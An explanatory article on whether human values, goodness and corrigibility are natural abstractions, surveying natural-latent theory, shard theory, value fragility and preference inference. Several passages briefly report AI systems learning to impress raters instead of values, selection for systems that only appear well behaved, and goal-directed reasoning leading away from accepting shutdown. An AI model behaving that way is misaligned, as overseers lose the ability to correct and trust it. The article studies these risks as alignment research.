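# Are human values, corrigibility and other normative concepts natural abstractions?

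## What a natural abstraction is, and what it would mean for a value to be one

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some of the information about a thing and drops the rest. The word "tree", for example, leaves out the position of every leaf. A *natural* abstraction is one that many different learners would arrive at, because the same information appears in many places and a learner can pick it up from any of them. Trees and temperature are the standard examples. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, much of human thought uses natural abstractions, so other minds, including AIs, should tend to form the same ones.

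The hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Alignment depends on concepts such as human values, goodness, cooperation and personhood. If those are natural abstractions, a capable AI system will probably form them on its own while learning to predict the world, and its designers can look for them inside it. If they are vague, differ between cultures, or make sense only to creatures with a human body and history, designers cannot count on that and would have to specify the concepts themselves, which philosophers have long tried to do without reaching agreement.

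### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explained the idea with a tree in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain everything there is to know about its trees, but it wouldn't mark where one tree stops or what makes two of them the same kind of thing. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk don't affect what a distant observer with limited memory will see, because noise from the air in between obscures them. A much shorter description contains nearly everything that matters at that distance. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction when it summarizes all the information about a thing that is relevant far away, and when the summary hardly changes with the exact meaning of "far".

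"Far" can mean distant in space, later in time, or another specimen of the same kind. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an explanatory essay on the theory, gives the example of a gas in a sealed container. Collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of the particles, but the energy stays the same, so the energy is the only information in the gas's present state that helps predict its state much later.

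In an interview with the AXRP podcast (2022), Wentworth split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the world contains structure of this sort. The second is that pressure to perform well shapes learners so that their inner organization mirrors that structure. Some everyday evidence supports the second claim. Neural networks that learn only to predict often end up with a single neuron for "tree", or a single direction (a vector in the network's internal activations that tracks how strongly a concept is present), across different designs and different data. Human language is also evidence. A child learns what "dog" means from one to five examples, but learning an arbitrary yes-or-no rule about one-megabyte images would take about as many labelled examples as there are possible images, a number with more than two million digits. The child must therefore have divided the world into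 a small stock of candidate things before hearing the word, and other people must have divided it in much the same way.

### Two tests: mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and David Lorell later formalized this picture mathematically. Their central object is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that an observer infers because it explains a pattern in the data. For a system with parts X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, a latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it passes two tests, at least approximately.

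The first test is mediation. Given Λ, the parts are independent of each other:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Leave out any one part, and the rest still suffice to recover Λ:

H(Λ | all parts except Xᵢ) ≤ ε, for every i

H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, and ε is a small tolerance. Mediation ensures that Λ contains all the information the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it contains little else. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a leave-one-out condition of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a stronger condition that requires each part to be enough on its own. With only two parts, the conditions are the same, because leaving one out leaves only the other.

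For example, a coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, might be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An experimenter flips the coin in two batches of 1,000, and the first batch gives 700 heads. Anyone who sees this will expect about 700 heads in the second batch, so the batches are far from independent. But an observer who already knew that the bias was 0.7 would expect 700 heads in the second batch whatever happened in the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because the proportion of heads in a batch has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or about 0.014, and either batch alone will usually give an estimate of the bias between 0.67 and 0.73.

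Wentworth and Lorell put a figure on "approximately" for a cruder quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance. Most of the 0.058 comes from coins whose probability of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.5, since either side could come up more often. Their theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

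Many systems have no natural latent. Three flips of the same coin have none. The bias can't be recovered from one flip, which is only a single bit. Any other candidate that an observer could recover from the first flip alone would amount to that flip itself, which does not make the other two independent. The bias becomes a natural latent only when there are many flips grouped into large batches, and then only to a sensible precision. The exact tally of heads over all the flips fails both tests. An observer who knows the tally and all the flips except one can work out the missing flip by subtraction.

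### What the theory guarantees

Suppose two reasoners assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, and each uses its own latent variables to fully explain the connection between those parts. Then a natural latent in the first reasoner's model is always a function of the second reasoner's latents. Only natural latents have this guarantee, and both results still hold under small violations of the tests.

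A mediator accounts for all the information that the two parts share. If an observer can recover the natural latent from either part alone, the latent belongs to that shared information, so the mediator determines it. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the second reasoner may use the raw data of either part as its latent, since each part trivially counts as a mediator. Translation succeeds in both cases only if the first reasoner's latent can be recovered from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

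This is narrower than "all minds will share our concepts". The reasoners must already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, and the theorem gives no assurance that a natural latent exists in any particular case. Nor need the latent be easy to find. A reasoner who simply stores the raw data has the natural latent only in the sense in which the molecular simulation has trees. To get from there to concepts that learners actually use, Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, which suits a learner short of memory. It is also the largest piece of information available from every part, which suits a learner that cannot afford to depend on any single input. (There are other routes to the same goal: *Condensation* presents a theory by Sam Eisenstat that approaches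 concept formation as a problem of encoding information.)

Researchers are still studying how much error the theory can tolerate. One definition lets a natural latent contain some random noise, while a stricter one requires the data to determine the latent and yields a cleaner theorem. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a strict one does too, but the forum version of their paper includes a correction noting a fatal flaw in the proof. In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, obtained a machine-checked proof that the strict latent's errors are at most 1,771 times those of the noisy one. Later work cut the factor to 96, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest a true value near 2. The size of the factor hardly matters for a gas, where the errors are tiny, but for something as messy as a person's values, a factor of 96 could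 make the error bound too loose to be useful.

### Values as a latent variable

How natural a category is depends on the data. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of tulips and sunflowers, which anyone can sort by height or colour. If someone painted every tulip in the world blue, the sensible categories would change. The guide contrasts "tulip" with "things that are polite to do in Victorian society", a less natural category because an outsider would not grasp it from a few examples. *The Concepts* treats laws, a similar case, as more natural. People can make and unmake laws, but at any given time many police officers, courts and citizens act on the same ones, so an alien who studied those people would have to include the laws in its model of them. Changing the laws requires changing what all these people do, not just looking at the data differently.

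For values, the parts can be a person's choices in different situations, such as what she does with a lost wallet, how she votes, and whether she tells a dying relative the truth. The candidate latent is what she values. Mediation then requires that once an observer knows her values, her conduct in one situation doesn't further help predict her conduct in another. Redundancy requires that the observer could ignore any one batch of situations and still work out her values from the rest.

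Mediation fails if income, mood or upbringing links her choices in ways that her values do not cover, unless the observer accounts for those factors separately, as the theory allows. Redundancy fails if she shows one set of priorities at work and another at home, and neither can be inferred from the other. A complete list of her choices could not replace her values in these tests, for the same reason that the tally of heads does not work for the coin.

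The result of the test depends on how the choices are divided. *The Concepts* obtains a natural latent for dogs by comparing large random sets of dogs, because a single dog may have three legs and so mislead about dogs in general. Applied to people, this method finds a latent almost too easily. Two large random halves of one person's choices will show the same statistics even if the person's habits are unconnected. Random halves of a population will likewise show the same spread of opinion even if half the people despise what the others revere, but few would call that latent the population's values. A more demanding test compares parts that differ in kind, such as work and home, two cultures, or ordinary life and an emergency.

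People's choices also don't reveal everything they value. A person may care about the happiness of strangers whom her choices will never affect, and, as Wentworth observes in *The Pointers Problem*, her behaviour then cannot show how much she cares. People care about things such as trees or other people's happiness as their own model of the world represents them, but they want those things to be real and not just appear so. The pointers problem is to say which structures in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to the things in a person's model. Some of those things, such as ghosts, may not correspond to anything.

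### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Natural abstractions would solve much of the pointers problem, and Wentworth is fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. The inputs are the things people care about, such as friends, food and liberty. If "friend" names a pattern that any good observer of human life would find, a person and an AI system can mean the same thing by it. People who disagree about how far liberty should give way to safety must already share a concept of liberty, or they would be disagreeing about different things. Any plan to give an AI system a goal in human terms requires such shared concepts. Someone who thinks that values themselves are too jumbled to be natural abstractions can still accept Wentworth's claim about the inputs.

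A further claim is that values *themselves* are natural abstractions. This claim is about people's caring about things and how much weight they give them. In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, Wentworth claimed to be agnostic about this and conceded that *Alignment By Default* had communicated the distinction badly. Niceness and cooperation seemed to Wentworth more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. The argument that human values are a stable variable which observers will find depends on values themselves being natural abstractions. Evidence on whether people's values stay the same across situations, or on how far cultures agree in their moral judgements, is directly relevant to this claim but barely relevant to the claim about inputs.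 Whether goodness is a natural abstraction is a separate question. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that the two terms have different origins and call up different mental pictures, so one could refer to a natural abstraction even if the other does not.

Another question is which minds would form the concept. Another participant in the 2022 discussion replied to Wentworth by comparing two shapes. Most civilizations would have a concept of a sphere. Most aliens would never think of the exact shape of a human body, but any alien that dealt with humans would soon need a mental shorthand for it. The commenter thought that human values are not like the sphere but are probably like the human shape, and warned that human minds are messy, that there may be several valid answers to what one person values, and that there are several ways to combine the answers for many people. An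 AI system trained on human writing has dealt with humans, so a plan to find the concept inside such a system and aim the system at it only requires human values to be like the human shape. Values would have to be like the sphere to support the expectation that kindness will develop in AI systems with little help, or that aliens will have a recognizable morality. The same applies to the view that norms of cooperation arise wherever agents must live together, at least if "agents" includes more than humans and their creations.

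Finally, a mind can have a concept without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand the victim's values very well. *Alignment By Default* treats learning the concept and acting on it as separate steps, and rates the second as much less likely. One obstacle, raised by a commenter on *The Concepts*, is that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too, and training on the approval of human judges does not obviously favour the first over a mixture of the two. Having the concept is enough for an argument that AI systems will understand people, but an argument that they will behave well also needs a premise about motivation, which evidence that the concept is natural cannot supply.

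### Corrigibility and the positions in dispute

The gap between having a concept and being motivated by it is widest for corrigibility. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and support correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, even when this keeps it from achieving its current goals. This disposition might be quite simple to describe and still be anti-natural, meaning that goal-directed reasoning tends to lead away from it, because a system can usually do less to achieve its goals, whatever they are, once someone has switched it off.

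Some people expect any good predictor of human beings to learn a stable variable behind their choices, much as it learns the concept of a tree. Others think human values are only a collection of heuristics, each tied to the circumstances that formed it. Some philosophers doubt that moral words follow a descriptive pattern, because people dispute them endlessly, because their boundaries are vague, or because only someone who shares the evaluative outlook can see what the cases have in common. Game theorists and some evolutionary thinkers focus on the problems agents face in living together, rather than on individual minds, and these problems may have the same few solutions everywhere. Others hope that idealized values, which people would hold after learning more and reflecting well, might converge even if present values do not. People also disagree about whether corrigibility has a simple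 core and whether a capable system that had learned the concept would stay corrigible.

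## The case that human values are a stable variable that observers will find

*Alignment By Default* starts from the idea that anyone who predicts people well must somehow be taking account of what they want. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their choices, so it must contain their values, just as a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees. But a designer could not use the simulation to make an AI system pursue those values until someone worked out which patterns of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth calls this correspondence between molecules and values the embedding.

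Wentworth argues that human values could have a simple summary despite their messy origins. Evolution assembled human motivation from whatever rules of thumb helped people's ancestors reproduce, which is an obvious reason to expect values to be hard to find and to lack a short description. But trees also have messy origins and complicated biology, and predictive networks still represent "tree" simply, because most of that complexity doesn't help an observer predict anything about other trees.

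On this argument, "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", because an observer can learn a great deal about other humans from one human. The information in such a concept divides roughly into components. The branching pattern is one component of "tree", and Wentworth expects values to be one component of "human".

This last step has the least support. An observer could predict a great deal about people by tracking hunger, status, kinship and habit separately, without a single variable for "values". Wentworth saw the difficulty, and his largest uncertainty in the essay is how to think about properties of natural abstractions. Even if the step succeeds, the values component would contain only what people have in common, because the abstraction "human" summarizes what one person reveals about other people far away. It would omit anything peculiar to one person or culture.

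Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brain-like AI systems might be motivated, narrowed the claim by distinguishing two meanings of "human values". One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which Byrnes said he would not recognize even from ten examples. The other is whatever people use the phrase to mean. A system that learns from human writing will pick up this second meaning even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. But Byrnes thought it was full of contradictions, and expected a system that maximized it to produce displays of virtue and signals of group loyalty.

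Wentworth largely agreed. He remained confident only that the inputs to values are natural abstractions, and later put the chance of that at 85% or more. He doubted that values themselves are, partly because people from different cultures agree much more on what a tree is than on what matters. The research programme has adjusted accordingly, and *The Plan* (2023) proposes searching an AI system's internal concepts for "a good alignment target" without committing to human values as that target.

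### From the concept to the goal

Byrnes illustrated why a ready-made concept would help. If a stranger who shares no language with you points to one power outlet and then another, you will take the stranger to mean power outlets, although "places to keep a screwdriver away from" fits both outlets equally well. If an AI system already had a prominent concept of human values, a few examples might pick it out in the same way.

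Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning and alignment, restated the point in terms of data. A system has plenty of unlabelled observations of life on Earth but few labelled examples of what people value. It needs fewer labels if values have a short description in terms of features it has already learned from the observations. Kosoy added that it still needs some labels and an assumption about how they relate to values, and that assumption can be wrong.

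Wentworth himself worries that any data on what people want is only a proxy for it. If human raters score a system's answers, for instance, the scores record what impressed the raters, and a system that learns to predict them perfectly has learned what impresses raters. Wentworth hopes the data will be too poor for that. A system that already has a simple embedding of human values could then score well by using it, and would never learn that modelling the raters works better. The data must therefore be good enough to indicate values, but too noisy for the system to work out how people collected it. Wentworth admits that data that meets both conditions may not exist.

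Developers might reach the window by trying many training objectives and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. This would also select for systems that only look well behaved, which Wentworth considers the most likely way to fail. Given a simple embedding, Wentworth put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7–14%, in line with the essay's overall estimate of about 10% for alignment by this path in the short term. The long-term figure is perhaps half that, because the method is unreliable and nobody could be sure it had worked. People would have to trust the system to help align its successors. This is attractive because a system with a basically correct model of human values would not pass on a small error that grows with each generation.

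### Reward as evidence about one's own values

*Alignment By Default* says little about what kind of thing a value is, and Wentworth acknowledged that researchers might fail to recognize the embedding even if they were looking straight at it. Four years later, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) offered an account of what values are. They start from how people talk. Someone who takes a job she thought she wanted and finds it dull will say she was wrong about what she wanted. People seem to hold and revise beliefs about their values, as they do about anything else.

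Revising a belief about values takes evidence, but it isn't obvious what that evidence could be, since facts about how the world is do not by themselves settle how it ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward, meaning signals such as pleasure and disgust that a person's brain produces. Their example is a diner trying escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They taste good, so the diner concludes that they are worth having. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers the estimate of their value. Next the diner learns that they are healthy and, already valuing health, raises the estimate without any new feeling. Finally, the diner reflects that people feel disgust at eating insects whatever else they care about. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about the diner's values, and the estimate partly recovers.

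The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Once one cause accounts for an observation, the observation is weaker evidence for another cause. If the theory is right, people should also use the other familiar patterns of reasoning from evidence when they work out what they value. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, de Font Reaulx defends a similar view called "evidentialism", in which reward signals are evidence about a quantity of basic value that the mind represents as its target.

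On this account, values are a latent variable that a person infers from her own rewards. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) explains the sense in which such a variable is real. No boy corresponds to Harry Potter, but anyone trying to predict or compress the books and films will do much better with the idea of a single boy who appears throughout. In the same way, a person's values are real exactly to the extent that a consistent set of valuations compactly describes her reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this is an empirical claim, though the essay offers no measurements to test it. If reward signals don't compress in this way, people who deny that a person has values are right.

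The same standard separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Having a child alters what a parent finds rewarding for years afterwards, and "one set of values before, another after" is the shorter description, so the values changed. Someone who expected to enjoy power and then recoils from trampling on others may realize that she would have recoiled at any earlier time too, in which case her values stayed the same and she had misjudged them. A commenter raised the case of rats that dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then like it. By Wentworth and Lorell's standard, the rats' values did not change if "the rat values a stable internal balance" describes both periods more compactly than two separate valuations do.

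This standard is looser than the tests for a natural latent. A set of valuations could compress a lifetime of a person's rewards well and still fail the redundancy test, if each part of her life revealed only some of the set. Several sets might also compress the rewards about equally well. And the reward signals are inside her head, while other people observe what she does and says, which Wentworth and Lorell regard as imperfect proxies for her values. The theory therefore gives a person a way to learn about her own values, but it doesn't show that an outside observer would reach the same answer.

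Drugs are the hardest case. If the left half of a television screen turns blue, a viewer blames the television. Wentworth and Lorell think people treat a drug rush similarly, as a fault in the signal rather than evidence about their values. Byrnes objected that plenty of people say they love the drug. He thinks whether someone disowns an urge depends on whether the thought of herself pursuing it feels good or bad. This is a serious difficulty. A viewer can learn how televisions break without relying on the picture, but if Byrnes is right, people rely partly on some feelings of reward to decide which others count as evidence.

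### Values and goodness

A system that learns about people from their writing will also encounter many statements about what they *should* value. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* treats these statements as the source of a separate concept, goodness. Wentworth suggests finding out what you value by imagining various things and noticing which of them produce a feeling of yearning, or "yumminess". Most people learn what is good from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films. Some of these lessons, such as not stealing, help everyone, while others, such as respecting one's elders, seem to serve the adults who teach them. What people value can conflict badly with what they have learned is good. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men but also feels shame or loneliness.

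If the distinction between goodness and values holds, it complicates the plan to find values inside a trained system. People often talk about goodness in public, but their yearnings are private and often hidden. So goodness may well be the concept that a learner can recover most easily from many separate texts, and Wentworth thinks it is a poor guide to what people actually want.

Byrnes thinks the distinction leaves out social norms that people sincerely want to follow, and that these make up much more of an ordinary person's values than the essay allows. For example, a 12-year-old girl may love crop tops with giant sweatpants because the older teenagers she admires wear them. Her taste follows a social norm, and she also sincerely wants to dress that way. The way she arranges her pillows at night, however, is a private desire that she has never mentioned to anyone. When her parents tell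 her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes, because she hasn't absorbed that norm.

Wentworth replied that the clothes belong to her true values if she now yearns for the style itself, however that yearning came about. If she is moved by anxiety or the wish to be liked, then being liked is the value. This keeps the two concepts distinct but weakens the argument from trees. If people come to value whatever their culture makes them yearn for, then two people with the same biology can have quite different values, and an observer who knows all about humans in general still won't know what either of them values.

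Another commenter raised a problem about yearning. A heroin addict and the gay man both long for something their society condemns, so the theory seems to treat them alike, although many people would say that only the addict is right to wish the longing away. The commenter said the difference lies in what each of them wants to want. Wentworth, answering a related question, said that heroin can overwrite a person's values, and that people have good reason to avoid this beforehand but no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it afterwards. That doesn't fit well with treating a drug rush as a faulty signal. Perhaps a single rush is a faulty signal and a long addiction is a change in values, but then an observer looking for a stable variable has to decide when one becomes the other.

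### Did evolution keep values simple?

None of this gives a reason to expect a person's values to have a short description, but the size of the genome might. In *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1*, Wentworth argued that a small genome has room for only tens or hundreds of inborn generators of values, each about as complex as a crude face detector. Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) argues that evolution can adjust behaviour through small genetic changes only if motivation passes through a few narrow channels, so human values should have few dimensions. The inconsistency of human values would then be an encouraging sign, because squeezing a lot of information through a narrow channel loses some of it.

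To show how much this would help, Zarncke borrowed a result from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a learner that watches an expert and tries to do as well by the expert's own standards. The expert's reward in each situation is a weighted sum of k features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will come within ε of the expert's total reward if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

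m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count, and 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. Zarncke set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. Then (ε(1−γ))² is one millionth, and

- for k = 10, m ≥ 20 × 1,000,000 × ln 400 ≈ 120 million;
- for k = 1,000, m ≥ 2,000 × 1,000,000 × ln 40,000 ≈ 21 billion.

Zarncke considers 21 billion demonstrations hopeless, but thinks that cutting that number by a factor of about 200 (177 on these figures) might make the problem solvable.

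The formula can't support that conclusion, because Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are enough, and a learner may need fewer. In their driving simulator, with 15 features, one two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate each of five driving styles. The tolerance is also much stricter than Zarncke intended. Reward is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total can reach 100, and an ε of 0.1 allows an error of only 0.1% of that total instead of the intended 10%. Setting ε to 10 reduces the two figures to about 12,000 and 2.1 million.

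More importantly, the proof requires far more demonstrations for a thousand features than for ten because of how it adds up errors. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the learner's shortfall in total reward can't exceed its largest error on any single feature. For a learner designed to keep that largest error small, the formula wouldn't need the factor k at the front, and k would appear only inside the logarithm. With Zarncke's original settings, that learner would need 12 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 million for a thousand. The result also takes the features as given. For human values, the features are the things people care about, and identifying them is a large part of the problem.

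Zarncke claimed to be confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers, and also proposed a direct test. Researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of options that bear on their values, then measure how well earlier choices predict later ones. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should improve little after around 150 comparisons. This would be better evidence than the formula, though predictions could also level off just because the questions were similar.

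One commenter argued that simple rewards don't imply simple values. The rule for training a language model to predict text fits on one line, but what the model learns can fill billions of parameters because it comes from the text. A brain with a few simple reward functions could likewise learn complicated values from a complicated life. The commenter also doubted that the genetic bottleneck was needed, since any effective learner must favour simple solutions anyway, and guessed that human values are not particularly simple, only small enough to leave the brain room for other things. In Byrnes's example of the 12-year-old, the drive to resemble the people she admires may be simple, inborn and nearly universal, but an observer who understood it perfectly would still have to find out whom she admires, and what they wear, before knowing what she values.

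## The case that values are heuristics tied to their contexts

Some writers on alignment doubt that an observer could treat people's many drives as a single variable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gave an evolutionary reason for this doubt in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection has one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading its distinctive genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people happily have sex with contraception, which would be pointless to a creature that cared only about fitness.

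Yudkowsky explains the gap by the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become the fat that keeps it alive until it mates in spring, so selection favoured brains that made sugar taste good. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, because this took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing every reward with one explicit goal. The result was "a thousand shards of desire", including tastes for status, music and learning for its own sake, which people pursue whether or not they still help anyone reproduce.

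A thousand is a loose figure, and not very far from Wentworth's estimate of tens or hundreds of inborn generators of values. The two sides disagree more about whether the drives form a unit. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* states a related thesis in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to specify a concept to a learner that does not yet have it. An AI that had to do the right thing without observing humans further would need a lot of data in its preferences. The condition matters because a system that has read a great deal about people already has much of that data.

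### What a small omission could cost

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that an almost complete copy of human values might produce a future worth almost nothing. A powerful system that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another system's values might include the feelings people enjoy but omit people's desire for those feelings to be about something real. It would create the feeling of having helped a friend without there being a friend to help. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would remove almost all of the future's value, though not that every omission would.

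Yudkowsky argues that a mind without boredom would not need to develop it to succeed, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is likely to be useful, and then uses the best option it has found over and over. In the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, a commenter objected that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to, so an agent might also produce novelty as a side effect. But people keep wanting to burn fuel, which produces the carbon dioxide, whereas the search that produces novelty would end. The essay itself places the danger in the initial definition of values. It argues that fully specified values are fairly robust, because a system could pursue them alongside another goal and still produce a good world if they interfered little with that goal.

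This complicates the plan to find values as a natural latent. The tests for a natural latent measure error in bits, and a latent that left out the dislike of repetition might predict ordinary conduct almost as well as one that included it. If Yudkowsky is right, a variable could pass both tests within a tight tolerance and still lack a value without which the future would be worthless.

### Dispositions that situations activate

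*Thou Art Godshatter* describes drives that humans inherit as a species. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, most of the variety in human values comes from learning during a person's life. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. Many such events form a "shard", a learned influence on her decisions that certain contexts activate. Her friendship shard will affect how she spends Saturday evening but may not affect how she fills in a tax return.

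The theory assumes that the inborn reward circuitry is crude and that people learn most of the rest. Pope said on AXRP that the genome sets the cortex's structure at birth but stores little information about behaviour there. Two people with the same inborn rewards can therefore end up with different shards if they lead different lives.

In Pope's account, values influence which plans come to mind as well as which plan a person prefers. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her to safety. It doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also get her out. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that habit and ease also affect which plans come to mind, and asked what makes some of these influences values. Pope answered that values are the influences that the person and other people endorse. A programmer who is better at Python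 than JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that improved her JavaScript until it was better than her Python, but she would mind one that stopped her being a good person.

If shard theory is right, a person's values as a whole will tend to fail the redundancy test, because an observer can't recover a shard from situations that never activate it. But one shard could still be a natural latent across the situations that do activate it. For example, an observer might learn about a person's friendship shard from any large enough sample of her evenings with friends. The theory therefore counts mainly against a single natural abstraction that covers all of a person's values, and is compatible with many that each cover some of them.

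Pope takes the fragility argument seriously and proposes to avoid the problem by copying the process that forms values instead of the finished values. A photograph of a painting captures the colours very accurately but misses the texture of the brushstrokes. A painter who copies it by hand will get the colours slightly wrong but will reproduce some of the texture without having thought about it. Likewise, an AI system that formed values the way people do might acquire parts of human values that nobody had thought to list. This could work even if human values are not a natural abstraction, provided the system's learning process is similar enough to that of people. On shard theory's own premises, the system would also need similar rewards and a similar history.

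### Concepts with feelings attached

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, also thinks that rewards leave people with a collection of habits, but he gives language a much larger role. Hunger and danger produce strong rewards and punishments. Someone who is well fed and safe experiences few of these but still has to decide what to do. Millidge suggests that people in this position rely on what their brains predict a person *should* do, which they learn mainly from their culture. Words such as "honest" and "selfish" stand for concepts in the brain's predictive model. These concepts acquire valence, a positive or negative charge, through association with things the person already likes or dislikes and through other people's approval.

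Valence also spreads from one concept to its neighbours. If a woman favours one policy and everyone around her mentions it together with a second, the two concepts move closer in her mind and she starts to favour the second, even though neither implies the other. Millidge thinks propaganda works much like this. The account also explains how a conversation can change someone's values, and why people act against values they profess, since habits built up by earlier rewards change more slowly than concepts do. Millidge expects philosophers who look for a coherent system behind human values to fail, like linguists who look for a grammar that covers every idiosyncrasy of a language.

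Yet Millidge, who calls much of the account speculative, expects AI systems trained on human writing to form value concepts much like people's, because people also learned theirs from language. So values can be a patchwork and still be easy for such a system to learn. The concepts it learns will be close to Byrnes's second meaning of "human values", which is whatever people use the phrase to mean, and would have been different if people had talked differently.

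### Separating what people want from how they err

All three accounts leave room for people to act against their own values, so an observer has to decide which actions show what someone wants and which are mistakes. For example, a woman might always choose fruit when she orders dessert a week ahead and cake when she orders at the counter. Two explanations, with made-up numbers for how much she values each dessert, fit her choices equally well.

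| Explanation | True values | Error | A week ahead | At the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | fruit 3, cake 2 | adds 2 to cake at the counter | fruit 3, cake 2: fruit | fruit 3, cake 4: cake |
| Guilt | fruit 2, cake 3 | adds 2 to fruit when ordering ahead | fruit 4, cake 3: fruit | fruit 2, cake 3: cake |

Now an assistant has to pick a dessert for her and can't ask. It should pick fruit if the first explanation is right and cake if the second is. Watching her choose more desserts won't help, because both explanations predict the same choice every time.

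Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They represent what a person wants by a reward function R, and everything that turns her wants into behavior, including her biases, by a planner p. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation. A planner and reward function fit her policy if p(R) = π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that always outputs π fits with every R.

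Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that this doesn't help. Three absurd pairs always fit:

- she wants nothing, and her planner just outputs π;
- she wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and always succeeds;
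- she wants *not* to do what she does, and always fails.

A short program can turn any fitting pair into the policy π, and π into any of these three pairs. Each therefore has a complexity of at most K(simplest fitting pair) + c, where c is small in any reasonable programming language. Negating both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation also gives a pair that fits. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't tell a woman who pursues what she loves, with some lapses, from one who hates all of it and is very bad at avoiding it.

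Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. The choices alone don't show how far each one falls short of what someone wanted, and people supply the missing information differently. In experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The result about mirror images holds even if the conjecture is false.

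The tests for a natural latent do somewhat better than simplicity. They rule out both a complete list of a person's choices and a reward function of zero, which contains no information and so can't explain why her choices go together. But a reward function R and its negative, −R, contain the same information, so if one passes, so does the other. An observer could find the variable that connects a person's choices without knowing whether she wants it to be high or low, or which part of the pattern is desire and which is error.

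Looking inside a person's brain might show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has very good cards and stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging from his confident play that he has the better hand. In the first case her decision algorithm uses her cards, and in the second it uses Bob's behaviour, so someone who could read the algorithm in her brain would know what she wants. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

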